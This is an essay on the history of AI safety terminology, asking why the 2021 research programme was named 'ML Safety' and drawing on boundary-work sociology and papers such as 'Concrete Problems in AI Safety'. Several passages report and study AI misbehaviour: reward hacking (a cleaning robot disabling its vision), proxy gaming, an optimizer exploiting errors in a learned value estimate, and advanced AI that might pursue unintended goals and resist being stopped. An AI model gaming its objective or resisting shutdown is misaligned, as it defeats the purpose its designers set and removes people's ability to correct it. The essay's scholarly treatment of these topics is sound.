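# Why "ML Safety"? The choice of a name and the search for academic standing

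## The names in use before 2021, and three explanations for a new one

ML Safety is a research programme concerned with preventing harm from machine learning systems. Dan Hendrycks and other machine learning researchers launched it in 2021 with the paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and a course, a newsletter and a workshop later took the same name. By then, researchers who worried about harm from artificial intelligence (AI) already spoke of "AI safety" and "AI alignment", and some had earlier preferred "AI control". Why did Hendrycks and the others add a new name?

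### How machine learning researchers judge each other's work

Machine learning (ML) means building computer systems that learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. It began in the late 1950s with a checkers program that improved its own play, as Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) recount in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*. ML techniques find statistical correlations in data and use them to improve some measure of performance. ML research also relies on measurement, and a typical paper proposes a method and reports its score on a benchmark, a test that other groups can run themselves.

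ML researchers publish mainly at conferences, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the best known. Authors take their names off the manuscript before they submit it. A few anonymous reviewers then score it and recommend whether to accept it. These reviewers are usually other ML researchers, and they may know nothing about the paper's topic. Since they are not supposed to know who wrote the paper, they have to judge from its title, abstract and vocabulary whether it belongs at the conference.

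Authors can get around this gate in two ways, though neither brings quite the same reward. They can post a preprint, a manuscript that no reviewer has approved, on a public server. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (Tao and Varshney, 2021) reports that arXiv, the largest such server for ML, hosts a large fraction of the field's papers. Or they can submit to a workshop, a small meeting on one theme that runs alongside a conference and usually reviews papers more lightly. Many people can read a preprint, but hiring committees look for accepted papers.

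New subfields also tend to start in workshops. Research on fairness in ML took shape around a workshop at ICML and grew into its own conference, which Dean and colleagues date to 2017. When they wrote, AI safety had workshops and panels at the big conferences and invited talks at a few sympathetic laboratories, but no conference of its own.

It also had an unusual subject, the existential risk that some researchers think AI could pose. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. These researchers usually worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Such a system, or a stronger successor, might pursue goals its makers never intended and resist attempts to stop it.

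Much of the discussion of this possibility took place on the websites LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found that close-knit networks and a shared jargon gave the group influence, and that it relied heavily on trust and reputation. An anonymous reviewer at NeurIPS does not share that jargon or trust.

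### The older names and what each one covered

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly history of work on existential risk from AI, dates the start of formal research to the 2000s. It presents two main figures for that period: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Both reasoned about AI systems as agents that maximise expected value. Yudkowsky's early term was "Friendly AI". The vocabulary became more standard in those years, but the names most relevant to this report came later.

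Shapiro and Shachter used the phrase "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper that hardly anyone cited. In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote in an essay of "the value alignment problem", meaning the problem of giving a machine objectives that match what people value. He may or may not have known the earlier paper. Rob Bensinger of MIRI picked up the phrase, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and it was later shortened to "AI alignment". Russell never settled on the word "alignment". He later wrote of "robustly beneficial" and then "provably beneficial" AI, and the subtitle of his 2019 book refers to "the problem of control".

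Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, also favored "control". In 2016 he was already using "alignment" in places, but he still preferred "AI control" for the problem of making sure that AI systems do not "competently pursue the wrong thing". The word "competently" excludes systems that fail because they are bad at their job. Sometime between 2016 and 2018 he renamed his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment*.

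The newer name then spread fast. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley, launched the *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum opened that July. Wikipedia's editors replaced "motivation control" with "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian published *The Alignment Problem*, a book for general readers, that October. OpenAI and DeepMind also used the word. Nearly all of this usage comes at least partly from MIRI, so in 2021 anyone who knew the history could still trace the word back to it.

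*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher who has long worked on existential risk, gives the original sense of "alignment" as a hard technical problem: how to make a system whose aims match yours so well that you can delegate to it and trust it not to act against you. This sense covers what a system is trying to do, but not what it is able to do. Before the term reached the mainstream, people soon began to use it also for the community in which it arose, for any technical work by that community, and for the whole task of keeping AI from destroying humanity. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, a language model that could do many tasks but did not reliably follow instructions, ML researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what we want. A newcomer in 2021 could therefore meet the word as an engineering term or as a label for a movement.

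The meaning of "AI safety" was also stretched, though in a different order. The term came into common use around 2015 as a name for work on existential risk, but it was broad enough to cover self-driving car crashes, and the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used it in that broad sense. At least one veteran of the field has since described the breadth as an attempt to gain legitimacy. If that is right, the motive that people now ascribe to "ML Safety" had already influenced how "AI safety" was used.

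The breadth of the term "AI safety" was a problem for people whose main concern was extinction. Some began to say "AI existential safety" to restore the focus on that risk, and Yudkowsky, among others, told people that "AI alignment" was the preferred term for the narrower problem. According to a 2021 doctoral thesis, "AI safety" had until recently been the usual name for technical work on existential risk, but "AI alignment" had overtaken it because it was more specific.

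Even so, the narrow sense of "AI safety" persisted. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts from the plain definition, under which the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Most researchers in the field would probably accept this definition if asked. Yet they often treat work on algorithmic bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal to AI safety or outside it, although the definition clearly includes such work. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?* warns students that the term intuitively means preventing accidents, but that many researchers mean something narrower.

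A group that wanted to recruit ML researchers in 2021 could choose between two existing names, and both had drawbacks. "Alignment" covered part of the subject and came from a small community. "AI safety" nominally covered all of it, but many people used it to mean something closer to "AI existential safety". Dean and colleagues, however, advise against taking the names of such subfields too seriously, since everyone agrees that AI systems should be safe, fair and able to run without constant supervision. They treat the names as metaphors for what each group sees as its own contribution.

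### Names that divide and names that join

Sociologists have studied how older sciences set themselves apart from other activities. Philosophers had long failed to agree on what separates science from everything else, but Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, observed that people draw the line every day. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. Gieryn asked how scientists draw this line and what they gain from it. He called the practice boundary work, the "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science" to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity.

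Gieryn connects boundary work to three professional goals. One is expansion, in which scientists who want authority over a domain that another profession claims emphasize how they differ from that profession. Another, which Gieryn called monopolization in 1983 and later writing often calls expulsion, is to exclude rivals who also claim to be scientists by labeling them "pseudo" or "amateur". The third is protection of autonomy, in which scientists avoid outside control by blaming bad consequences on the people who use their results.

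His fullest example is John Tyndall, who followed Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and spent much of his career asking the Victorian public to support science. Tyndall faced two obstacles. The first was the churches' authority over education and explanations of nature. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, for example, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. The second was that engineers had built the railways and telegraphs, and many Britons thought they had done so without help from scientists.

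Tyndall described science as useful and empirical when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical and pure when he contrasted it with engineering. He stressed in the first case that scientists checked theory against observed fact. In the second, he portrayed engineers as stopping at facts and wanting money, while scientists looked for the laws behind the facts and wanted only to know. He told one audience that a student of science had no more need than Homer to justify his work by its uses.

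Tyndall's two portraits of science hardly match, but Gieryn argues that both are true, because science is both empirical and theoretical. Tyndall chose the one that served him best against each opponent. In Gieryn's account, tensions inside science supply the possible descriptions, and interests guide the choice among them. Likewise, evidence that the name "ML Safety" was useful to the people who chose it does not show that the name was false or that they did not believe in it.

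In Gieryn's example of expulsion, anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh fought George Combe, the leading local champion of phrenology, which claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. They kept him out of a university chair, and he failed to get a phrenological section into the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Meanwhile, physiological psychology absorbed selected ideas from phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall. A discipline can take in ideas and still keep out the people who promoted them, and a new name would help it do that.

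Gieryn expected the concept to apply to specialties within a science too, and Tao and Varshney have applied it to ML research. They also summarize a study by Grodal (2018) of nanotechnology, whose history parallels that of "AI safety". The founding communities began by widening the definition of nanotechnology to bring in allies. Newcomers adopted the label once it attracted money and attention. The founders then felt that their identity and resources were threatened, so they narrowed the definition again and policed who could use the label.

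A name can also do the opposite and help people with different aims work together. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, which Annie Alexander, a sugar heiress and amateur naturalist, founded in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to study evolution and the environment, and he needed the help of amateur collectors, patrons, field hands and university administrators. Few of them had any reason to care about his theories, but they cooperated anyway, helped by his strict instructions for collecting and describing specimens and by a shared interest in things such as California's birds and mammals and the land they lived on.

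Star and Griesemer call things of this kind boundary objects. Each group can adapt a boundary object to its own needs, but it remains recognisably the same thing across all of them. It is "weakly structured in common use" and becomes strongly structured when one group uses it for its own work. They conclude that people can cooperate without consensus.

Star later objected to the habit of calling any vague word a boundary object, in an article whose French version is titled *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* She pointed out that the original idea included more than flexible meaning. It also covered the practical arrangements for work that the object has to serve, and the movement between its loose shared form and its tailored local ones. By that standard the name "ML Safety" does not qualify, though a list of research problems might if several groups worked from it. *A research agenda on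 oral health care as a boundary object* (2021) offers some precedent, since it treats an agenda as something that patients and practitioners can share.

Different evidence would support each idea. If the name is used for boundary work, its users should contrast themselves with somebody else. If it is a boundary object, at least two groups should work under the name and understand it differently. For example, an ML researcher might think of reliable image classifiers, while an alignment researcher thinks of extinction.

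### Three explanations and what each predicts

The first explanation is that Hendrycks and his colleagues chose the name to appeal to reviewers. "ML" identifies the paper as part of a conference reviewer's own field, and "safety" is a word any engineer accepts. If this explanation is right, the name should appear with methods that reviewers know how to judge, such as experiments and benchmarks, and in venues that have reviewers. It should matter much less on a web forum, where posts don't need a reviewer's approval.

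Another possible explanation is that the name was a way to avoid stigma. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a researcher who spent twelve years arguing about AI risk, describes AI researchers who at first had not heard of existential risk and then became actively hostile to the idea. Later they granted AI safety a grudging respect, and by the eve of 2023, the year many of them signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, alignment "of a sort" had become a major topic. This is one participant's recollection, and others in the field may remember less hostility. If the name did serve to avoid stigma, people using it should have concealed existential risk, and the name should become less common as the stigma falls. One paper's omission isn't enough to show concealment, because authors also leave things out for lack of space or because another paper covers them. Evidence of concealment would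 be omissions where the subject was relevant and the audience might have objected.

On the content reading, the name marks a real difference in subject matter. If so, the problems listed under "ML Safety" should differ from those listed under "AI safety" and "alignment", and members of the programme should use the name among themselves, when they have no outsiders to impress. The list has to be compared with what people in AI safety worked on in practice, because the plain definition in *What Is AI Safety?* covers every harm from AI, and no list could count as new by that standard.

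These predictions overlap. A paper that never mentions extinction fits the stigma and reviewer explanations equally well, since reviewers may dislike speculation of any kind. A distinctive list of problems could reflect the authors' convictions or their guess about which problems reviewers would accept. A name can fall out of use because the stigma has gone or because its main promoters have moved on to other work.

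More than one of these explanations can be true. On Gieryn's account, Tyndall gave different audiences different reasons and was sincere with all of them. A research group can likewise choose a name both because it is accurate and because it will be well received. The best evidence of how much each motive counted is what members of the programme wrote for readers who already shared their worries, when they had no reviewer to satisfy and little stigma to fear.

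## Two earlier models: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the safety engineers

Before 2021, two groups had written for technical readers about the safety of machine learning (ML). "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by researchers from AI laboratories and universities, listed research problems under the name "AI safety". Around the same time, other researchers began to apply safety engineering methods to ML, and some called the subject "machine learning safety".

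### Accidents and the cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is about accidents in ML systems. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who worked at Google Brain, wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. They call it an accident when a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, and the resulting system does something harmful that the designer didn't expect. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective function (the formula that scores the system's behavior during training), trained the system carelessly, or made some other mistake in building it.

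Amodei and colleagues usually call their subject "accidents", and they treat fairness, privacy, security, deliberate abuse and economic effects as separate topics, though they expect some overlap. They note in passing that people often call the reduction of accident risk "AI safety" in public discussions, and they use that term in their title.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups five problems by where the design went wrong and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Two of the problems, negative side effects and reward hacking, come from a wrong objective function. As an example of a negative side effect, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the vase has no effect on its score. In reward hacking, a system raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a robot rewarded for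 seeing no mess might disable its own vision.

Scalable oversight is about an objective that is correct but takes too much work to check often. The robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but nobody wants to answer a question about every object, so it has to generalize from a few answers. The other two problems can arise even when the objective is right. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without disastrous trials, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions that differ from the training data. A robot that learned its job on factory floors might use chemicals too harsh for an office.

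Amodei and colleagues discuss possible methods for each problem in ordinary ML terms. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer could penalize a robot by $d(s_i, s_0)$, the distance between the environment's present state, $s_i$, and its initial state, $s_0$. But then the robot would resist every change, including changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This is better, but doing nothing can also cause harm, for example if the robot suddenly stops acting while it carries a heavy box. Another idea is to penalize the robot for gaining control over its surroundings. But the standard measure of control counts the distinguishable effects an agent can have, not their size, so a button that cuts power to a million houses adds only one bit.

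"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes distributional shift as the case where a model learns from data with distribution $p_0$ and then has to work on data with distribution $p^*$. If only the mix of inputs changes, and each input still has the same probability of each correct answer, researchers can estimate how well the model will do on the new data by weighting each training example $x$ by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. The estimate becomes very unreliable when the two distributions are far apart, and nobody can test whether only the mix of inputs has changed. The paper also suggests an experiment that an ML researcher could start without holding any opinion about superintelligence, which is to build a speech recognizer whose confidence drops when noise or an unfamiliar accent causes it to make mistakes.

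### What they wrote about extreme scenarios

Amodei and colleagues cite Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about AI far more capable than people, and observe that much of the public discussion of accidents had focused on extreme scenarios involving such AI. They think that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They conclude that small accidents are a concrete threat, and that the risk of larger ones is harder to gauge but still worth preparing for.

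"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also contrasts its approach with the work of two other groups. Researchers on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery, had formally verified the federal aircraft collision avoidance system, but they had done little with modern ML, where such proofs are often infeasible. The second group, a "futurist community" that includes MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, had studied advanced AI without much attention to current ML systems. Amodei and colleagues describe MIRI's work as more philosophical and their own as empirical.

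"Concrete Problems" does a mild form of boundary work. Like Tyndall, it describes itself differently depending on the comparison, as more up to date than the engineers and more empirical than the futurists. However, it does not try to exclude either group. It credits MIRI with work on some of the same problems, and it acknowledges that informal posts by two of its authors inspired parts of the paper. One source was Christiano's blog, *AI Control*. Christiano also had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

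Olah (2016) announced "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on Google's research blog in a post titled *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to base the discussion on real ML research.

Amodei explained his reasons at more length that August in a conversation with Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). He recalled that ML researchers had written about several of the problems, but in largely unconnected parts of the literature. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to work on systems that people were already building or would build within a few years.

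He did not think the futurists were wrong about the dangers. He thought problems such as reward hacking would lead to their scenarios in a system more powerful than people. He called his difference with them tactical, because he preferred problems that researchers could test, fix and test again. He said so publicly, on the podcast of an organization that worries about extinction, so he was not hiding his view in the way the stigma explanation requires. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also mentions these scenarios and gives reasons for setting them aside.

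### A warm reception from both sides

Amodei told Baum that the response to *Concrete Problems* had been more positive than he expected. The press portrayed the authors as serious engineers, with headlines such as "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns". ML researchers liked the paper, including some who had no patience with talk of extinction. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, told the technology news site GeekWire that existential risk was "way overblown" and that an asteroid was much more likely to destroy life on Earth. But according to Amodei, Etzioni said of the paper, "These are the right people asking the right questions."

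Amodei thought that skeptics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, and that the paper satisfied them because researchers could work on its problems. He was judging his own paper's success, but his account fits with *Concrete problems in AI safety* (2017), a post on a blog that summarizes computing research. The post repeats the paper's definition of accidents and welcomes greater awareness of what might go wrong.

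People who worried about existential risk were also pleased. Writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) called the paper a milestone and considered it relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. She was not a neutral judge, since she had commented on the paper before publication and her institute had funded one of its authors. MIRI's praise is more significant, because Amodei and colleagues had just described MIRI's research as philosophical. Its newsletter called the paper "a very promising new AI safety research agenda", and MIRI recommended it alongside two of its own agendas.

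The list of five problems is therefore a fairly good example of a boundary object. An ML researcher could see the problems as faults in today's systems, a reader of Bostrom could see them as early, small versions of a catastrophe, and both could work on the same experiments. Others have since used the list for their own purposes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), for example, matches three of the problems to real-world cases and looks for aspects of those cases that the original framework misses.

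If ordinary ML language and a list of experiments could win over both Etzioni and MIRI under the name "AI safety", that counts against the idea that Hendrycks and his colleagues had to rename the subject before ML researchers would listen.

But Amodei and colleagues released the paper as a preprint, and Google's publication page lists no other venue, so we can learn little from its success about how anonymous conference reviewers would respond. Readers of the preprint could see that the authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Etzioni praised "the right people" as well as the right questions. A conference reviewer can judge only the questions, so a name that identifies the work as ML might matter more there.

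What people associated with "AI safety" may also have changed in the meantime. *Concrete problems in AI safety* (2021), a blogger's reading notes from that January, begins with three books on AI safety by Bostrom, Russell and Max Tegmark, which the blogger describes as focused on long-term existential risk. The blogger then presents the paper as being about AI safety "in current times", so for this reader, at least, the term needed a qualifier to cover work on present-day systems.

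### Varshney's definition of safety

Five months before *Concrete Problems* appeared, Kush Varshney of IBM, who later worked with Tao to apply Gieryn's ideas to ML research, proposed a general definition of safety for ML in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016). The paper addressed engineers and statisticians, and Varshney presented the work that February at the Information Theory and Applications Workshop in La Jolla, California. In the acknowledgments he thanks Cynthia Rudin, another ML researcher, "for asking what he means by 'safety.'"

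His answer, taken from the engineering literature, is that safety is the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted event counts as harmful only if its severity exceeds some threshold, so a minor annoyance is not a safety issue. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities, which more knowledge could remove in principle but perhaps not in practice. A casino that knows the odds of its roulette wheel faces risk, while the first passengers on a new kind of aircraft also face epistemic uncertainty.

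Varshney's main point is that the usual way of training ML systems deals only with risk. Suppose a model $h$ takes an input $X$, such as a patient's test results, and predicts an output $Y$, such as a diagnosis. A loss function $L$ measures how far the prediction is from the truth. The model's risk is its average loss over all the cases it could meet:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X), Y)]$$

Nobody can calculate this exactly, because the true distribution of cases is unknown. Researchers therefore minimize the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the examples they have. With enough examples drawn from the right distribution, the empirical risk approaches the true one. Varshney gives several reasons why minimizing it may not make a system safe. The examples may come from a different distribution than the cases the system will meet. Even if they come from the right one, they may include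 almost no rare cases, and the model's behavior on them will depend on its built-in assumptions. A doctor who will use the model on a handful of patients also cares less about its average loss than about the worst error it could make. And $L$ usually measures an abstract distance between two outputs, not injury or loss of life.

Not every application needs this extra care. Varshney puts medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing in "Type A", where decisions can profoundly affect people and good data is often scarce. "Type B" includes choosing the compression level for streamed video or the top story on a news site. Mistakes in these applications do little harm, and developers can test the system on millions of users, so minimizing average loss is enough.

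For Type A he adapts four strategies from older branches of engineering. The first is to exclude a hazard from the design, as airship builders do when they avoid hydrogen. In ML this could mean using models that people can interpret and leaving out inputs that do not cause the outcome. Engineers also build in reserves, such as a beam that can bear more than its expected load. Varshney's equivalent is to let $\theta$ stand for what the designer does not know about the data and to choose the model $h$ that minimizes

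$$\max_{\theta} \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}$$

where $R^*(\theta)$ is the lowest risk a designer could have achieved by knowing $\theta$. The chosen model then stays as close as possible to the best achievable one even in the worst case. A system can also fail safely, as a fuse does, by declining to make a prediction and passing the case to a person. Finally, there are safeguards outside the core design, such as audits, training for users and open data.

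Varshney treats both fairness and privacy as safety issues. One of his safety reserves limits how much more risk of harm a model may impose on a protected group than on everyone else. Amodei and colleagues list fairness and privacy as related topics. Varshney's use of "safety" is therefore wider than theirs in this respect, and much wider than that of AI safety researchers who treat algorithmic bias as marginal.

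Varshney does not discuss existential risk and mentions advanced AI only once. He remarks that whether one regards ML systems as mere tools, as systems that will soon surpass human intelligence, or as something in between, they are parts of larger systems that may need safety engineering. His definition does not exclude extinction, which would be an extremely harmful outcome of very uncertain probability, but he applies it to loans and diagnoses.

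In October 2016, Varshney and Alemzadeh expanded the paper into *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, which explicitly set out to define "machine learning safety". Homa Alemzadeh had studied fourteen years of reports to US regulators about accidents with surgical robots, and these robots became one of the paper's main examples. The paper also discusses a self-driving car that killed a person when it failed to brake for a white truck against a bright sky, and a system for approving loans for solar panels in rural India. Loan applicants' surnames indicated their religion and caste, and using surnames made the system's predictions slightly more accurate but less fair.

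Varshney and Alemzadeh also consider a biased advertising system that shows someone a worse-paid job, which might lower that person's quality of life years later. They decline to call this a safety issue because the harm is "delayed and only hypothetical". A skeptic could have described extinction in the same words, though Varshney and Alemzadeh were not writing about it.

### The survey of dependable models

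By 2021 this line of work was large enough for a survey of about 300 papers, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021). The survey's main application is self-driving cars. Its authors worked at NVIDIA, which makes chips for AI, and at the University of Texas at Austin. They posted it as a preprint in June 2021, and by March 2022 they had revised it in the format of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that publishes many computer science journals.

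In the revised version, Mohseni and colleagues distinguish three terms that ML researchers often use interchangeably. Safety applies to a whole system, such as a car, and means the processes that minimize hazards from malfunctioning parts. Dependability applies to a single component, and for an ML model it means making few prediction errors in use. Security means protection against people who intend harm. They note that, by these definitions, their survey is mostly about dependability. It covers methods for making a model reliable but not the safety of the complete car.

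Mohseni and colleagues see a gap between ML research and the standards that engineers already follow, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles. These standards call for a written specification that an inspector can trace through the code, but an ML model has no such specification. They cite a review of automotive software that found that about 40% of established safety methods do not apply to ML models. They sort ML research into three replacement strategies: designing models that are inherently safe, improving performance and robustness, and detecting errors while the system runs.

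Their statement of scope, definitions and list of open challenges concern vehicles, sensors and prediction errors, and do not mention extinction. The revised version also lists the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and his colleagues among related surveys and describes it as a set of research problems for improving ML safety, a name the engineers saw no need to explain.

### What "ML safety" meant to a reader in 2021

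An ML researcher or engineer who came across the phrase "ML safety" in 2021 would probably have thought of preventing model failures in cars, hospitals and other places where failure hurts people. The literature under that heading was varied. *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, a November 2021 survey, cites work on safe trial-and-error learning, formal analysis of neural networks, defects in ordinary software and even the safety of athletes' training. Such a reader would have expected a paper on "ML safety" to be about reliability, and would have had little reason to suspect that it was motivated by concern about human extinction.

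At least one person had already used the phrase with extinction in mind. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018), a post on a personal blog, responds to a newspaper article in which Etzioni called worry about superintelligence a "fringe argument" among AI scientists. The blogger thought that ML researchers saw themselves as scientists and would scoff at philosophers who called their work dangerous. The blogger suggested that "ML Safety Researchers" could close this gap by working on concrete problems they could test now, without getting into "the philosophical and existential weeds". *Concrete Problems* comes first on the blogger's list of examples.

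The post anticipates much of the case for a name like "ML Safety", but it is only one blog post, and there is no sign that Hendrycks knew of it. The engineering sense of the phrase was much better established, which would have made it attractive to anyone who wanted reviewers' trust or wanted to avoid the stigma of talking about extinction. It was less suited to naming a new subject, because readers who knew the phrase already associated it with robustness and error detection. If Hendrycks and his colleagues meant something different, they had to explain the difference in the paper.

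## What the 2021 paper says and what it leaves out

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) explains what ML Safety covers but not why it is called that. Dan Hendrycks of UC Berkeley wrote the paper with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt, also of Berkeley. Schulman and Steinhardt had earlier co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of safety problems published under the older name.

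### The definition and the four areas

Hendrycks and colleagues define ML Safety research as any ML research that tries to make "the adoption of ML more beneficial". They emphasize "long-term and long-tail risks", the latter being risks from events that are individually rare but can be extreme. They don't specify how long "long-term" is, so an engineer could take it to mean the ten-year life of a product, while a reader of Bostrom could take it to mean the future of humanity.

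The 2021 paper's definition depends on who does the work and with what tools, whereas Varshney had defined safety by the kind of event it prevents. A new law or a mathematical theory of rational agents might prevent much harm, but neither would count as ML Safety research, because neither is ML research.

Hendrycks and colleagues concentrate on cases where more capable systems would be less safe, and on problems they expect to become harder during the decade. This leaves out any flaw that would disappear by itself as models improve. They sort twelve problems into four areas they call robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

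Robustness means withstanding hazards, whether from unusual events or from attackers. A self-driving car has to recognize a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, and it has to ignore one that is printed on a shirt. Attackers are harder to deal with because they look for the model's weaknesses. In the version of this problem that researchers usually study, an attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, such as an image, so that the model misclassifies $x + \delta$. The change has to satisfy

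$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change and $\varepsilon$ is a small limit. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against concentrating too heavily on this simplified case. The author of a malicious program doesn't need it to look almost identical to a harmless one, as long as it gets past the detector. Someone who wants to fool a copyright filter can simply rotate the picture.

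Monitoring means detecting hazards. One research problem in this area is anomaly detection, which is meant to warn a system's operators when something unfamiliar happens. A useful detector has to catch most real hazards and raise few false alarms, or operators will start ignoring it. In 2021, detectors for large images could not reliably recognize random noise as unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues also want detectors to notice people who misuse a model, for example to plan a cyberattack. These people have a reason to try new methods, since familiar ones are easier to spot.

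In this paper, alignment means giving ML systems good objectives and making sure the systems optimize them safely. One alignment problem is proxy gaming, which "Concrete Problems" called reward hacking. People usually cannot measure what they value, so they give a system a measurable substitute. Hendrycks and colleagues retell the story of a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to collect it.

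They connect this problem with robustness. Suppose that $U(x)$ is the true value of an outcome $x$ and that a neural network has learned an estimate of it, which is wrong by some error $e(x)$:

$$\hat{U}(x) = U(x) + e(x)$$

If a second system then searches for the outcome with the highest $\hat{U}$, it will tend to find outcomes where $e$ is large, because a large error raises the score just as real value does. The second system then acts as an attacker, though nobody intended it to, so the network that estimates value needs the same protection as a malware detector.

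Systemic safety means using ML to reduce hazards in the setting where people use an ML system. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples. Models could find and repair insecure code, since a criminal might take over an autonomous system through the ordinary software around it. In the second example, which they call speculative, models could make forecasts for political leaders and military commanders. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons were dependable devices, yet misunderstandings during the Cold War nearly led to disaster.

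A footnote in the appendix gives a reason for dividing the subject this way. On this account, risk is roughly exposure to a hazard multiplied by the harm it does. A wet floor is a hazard, but people who heed the warning sign are less exposed to it, and a fall does less harm to a young adult than to an elderly person. Robustness makes a system less vulnerable to hazards, monitoring reduces its exposure to them, and alignment keeps it from creating hazards itself. The footnote doesn't mention the fourth area, which fits the scheme less neatly because it concerns the world around the system.

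### Lessons from aviation, nuclear power and defense

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for starting safety research early, and nearly all their evidence comes from older technologies. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense by Frola and Miller, which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They also point to the internet, whose designers gave no thought to security, and decades of patches have not made up for it.

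Hendrycks and colleagues use Boeing to show how competition can compromise safety. The company kept unsafe design choices in its 737 MAX to keep pace with its rivals, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. They add that regulators rarely act until after a catastrophe, and quote a saying that "aviation regulations are written in blood". People who worry about extinction make a similar argument about companies racing to build powerful AI, but a reader can accept the argument about Boeing without holding any view on superintelligence.

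"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" models its approach to monitoring on high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work and have been relatively successful at avoiding catastrophe. Examples include the operators of nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The paper suggests that such organizations may one day run the most hazardous ML systems.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* argues that methods from older branches of engineering will not be enough. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, divided into parts they can test and repair separately. An ML model consists of numerical weights that nobody can read, and a short patch will not remove its errors. It may also develop abilities that its designers did not expect. The paper notes that methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, and argues that we should not expect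 methods for software to carry over to ML.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" comes close to what Gieryn calls expansion, a bid for another profession's territory. Safety already had its experts, and Hendrycks and colleagues borrow their best-known cases, then explain why ML researchers have to do the work themselves. They also criticize their own field, which had spent years on accuracy, speed and scale.

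Hendrycks and colleagues do not contrast their work with that of the alignment community. "Concrete Problems" had called MIRI's work more philosophical than its own and set extreme scenarios aside. The 2021 paper does neither. They may have wanted the new name to separate them from people who talked about extinction, but they do not mention those people.

### Which words appear, and where

A count of the words in the first version, from September 2021, shows how far this silence extends.

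| Word or phrase | Main text | Appendix | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| existential | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AGI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| superintelligence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| catastrophe, catastrophic | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| alignment | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| AI safety | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the 2021 paper, "existential" appears once and "AI safety" twice, always in the titles of cited papers. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore never use "AI safety", the established name of the field, in their own sentences, even to say how "ML safety" differs from it. They do use "alignment", which is the title of a section.

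The five mentions of catastrophe in the main text also have little to do with AI. Three are in the passage on regulation and aviation, one describes high-reliability organizations, and one refers to the Cold War. The Cold War mention does concern a threat to humanity, but one posed by people with nuclear weapons.

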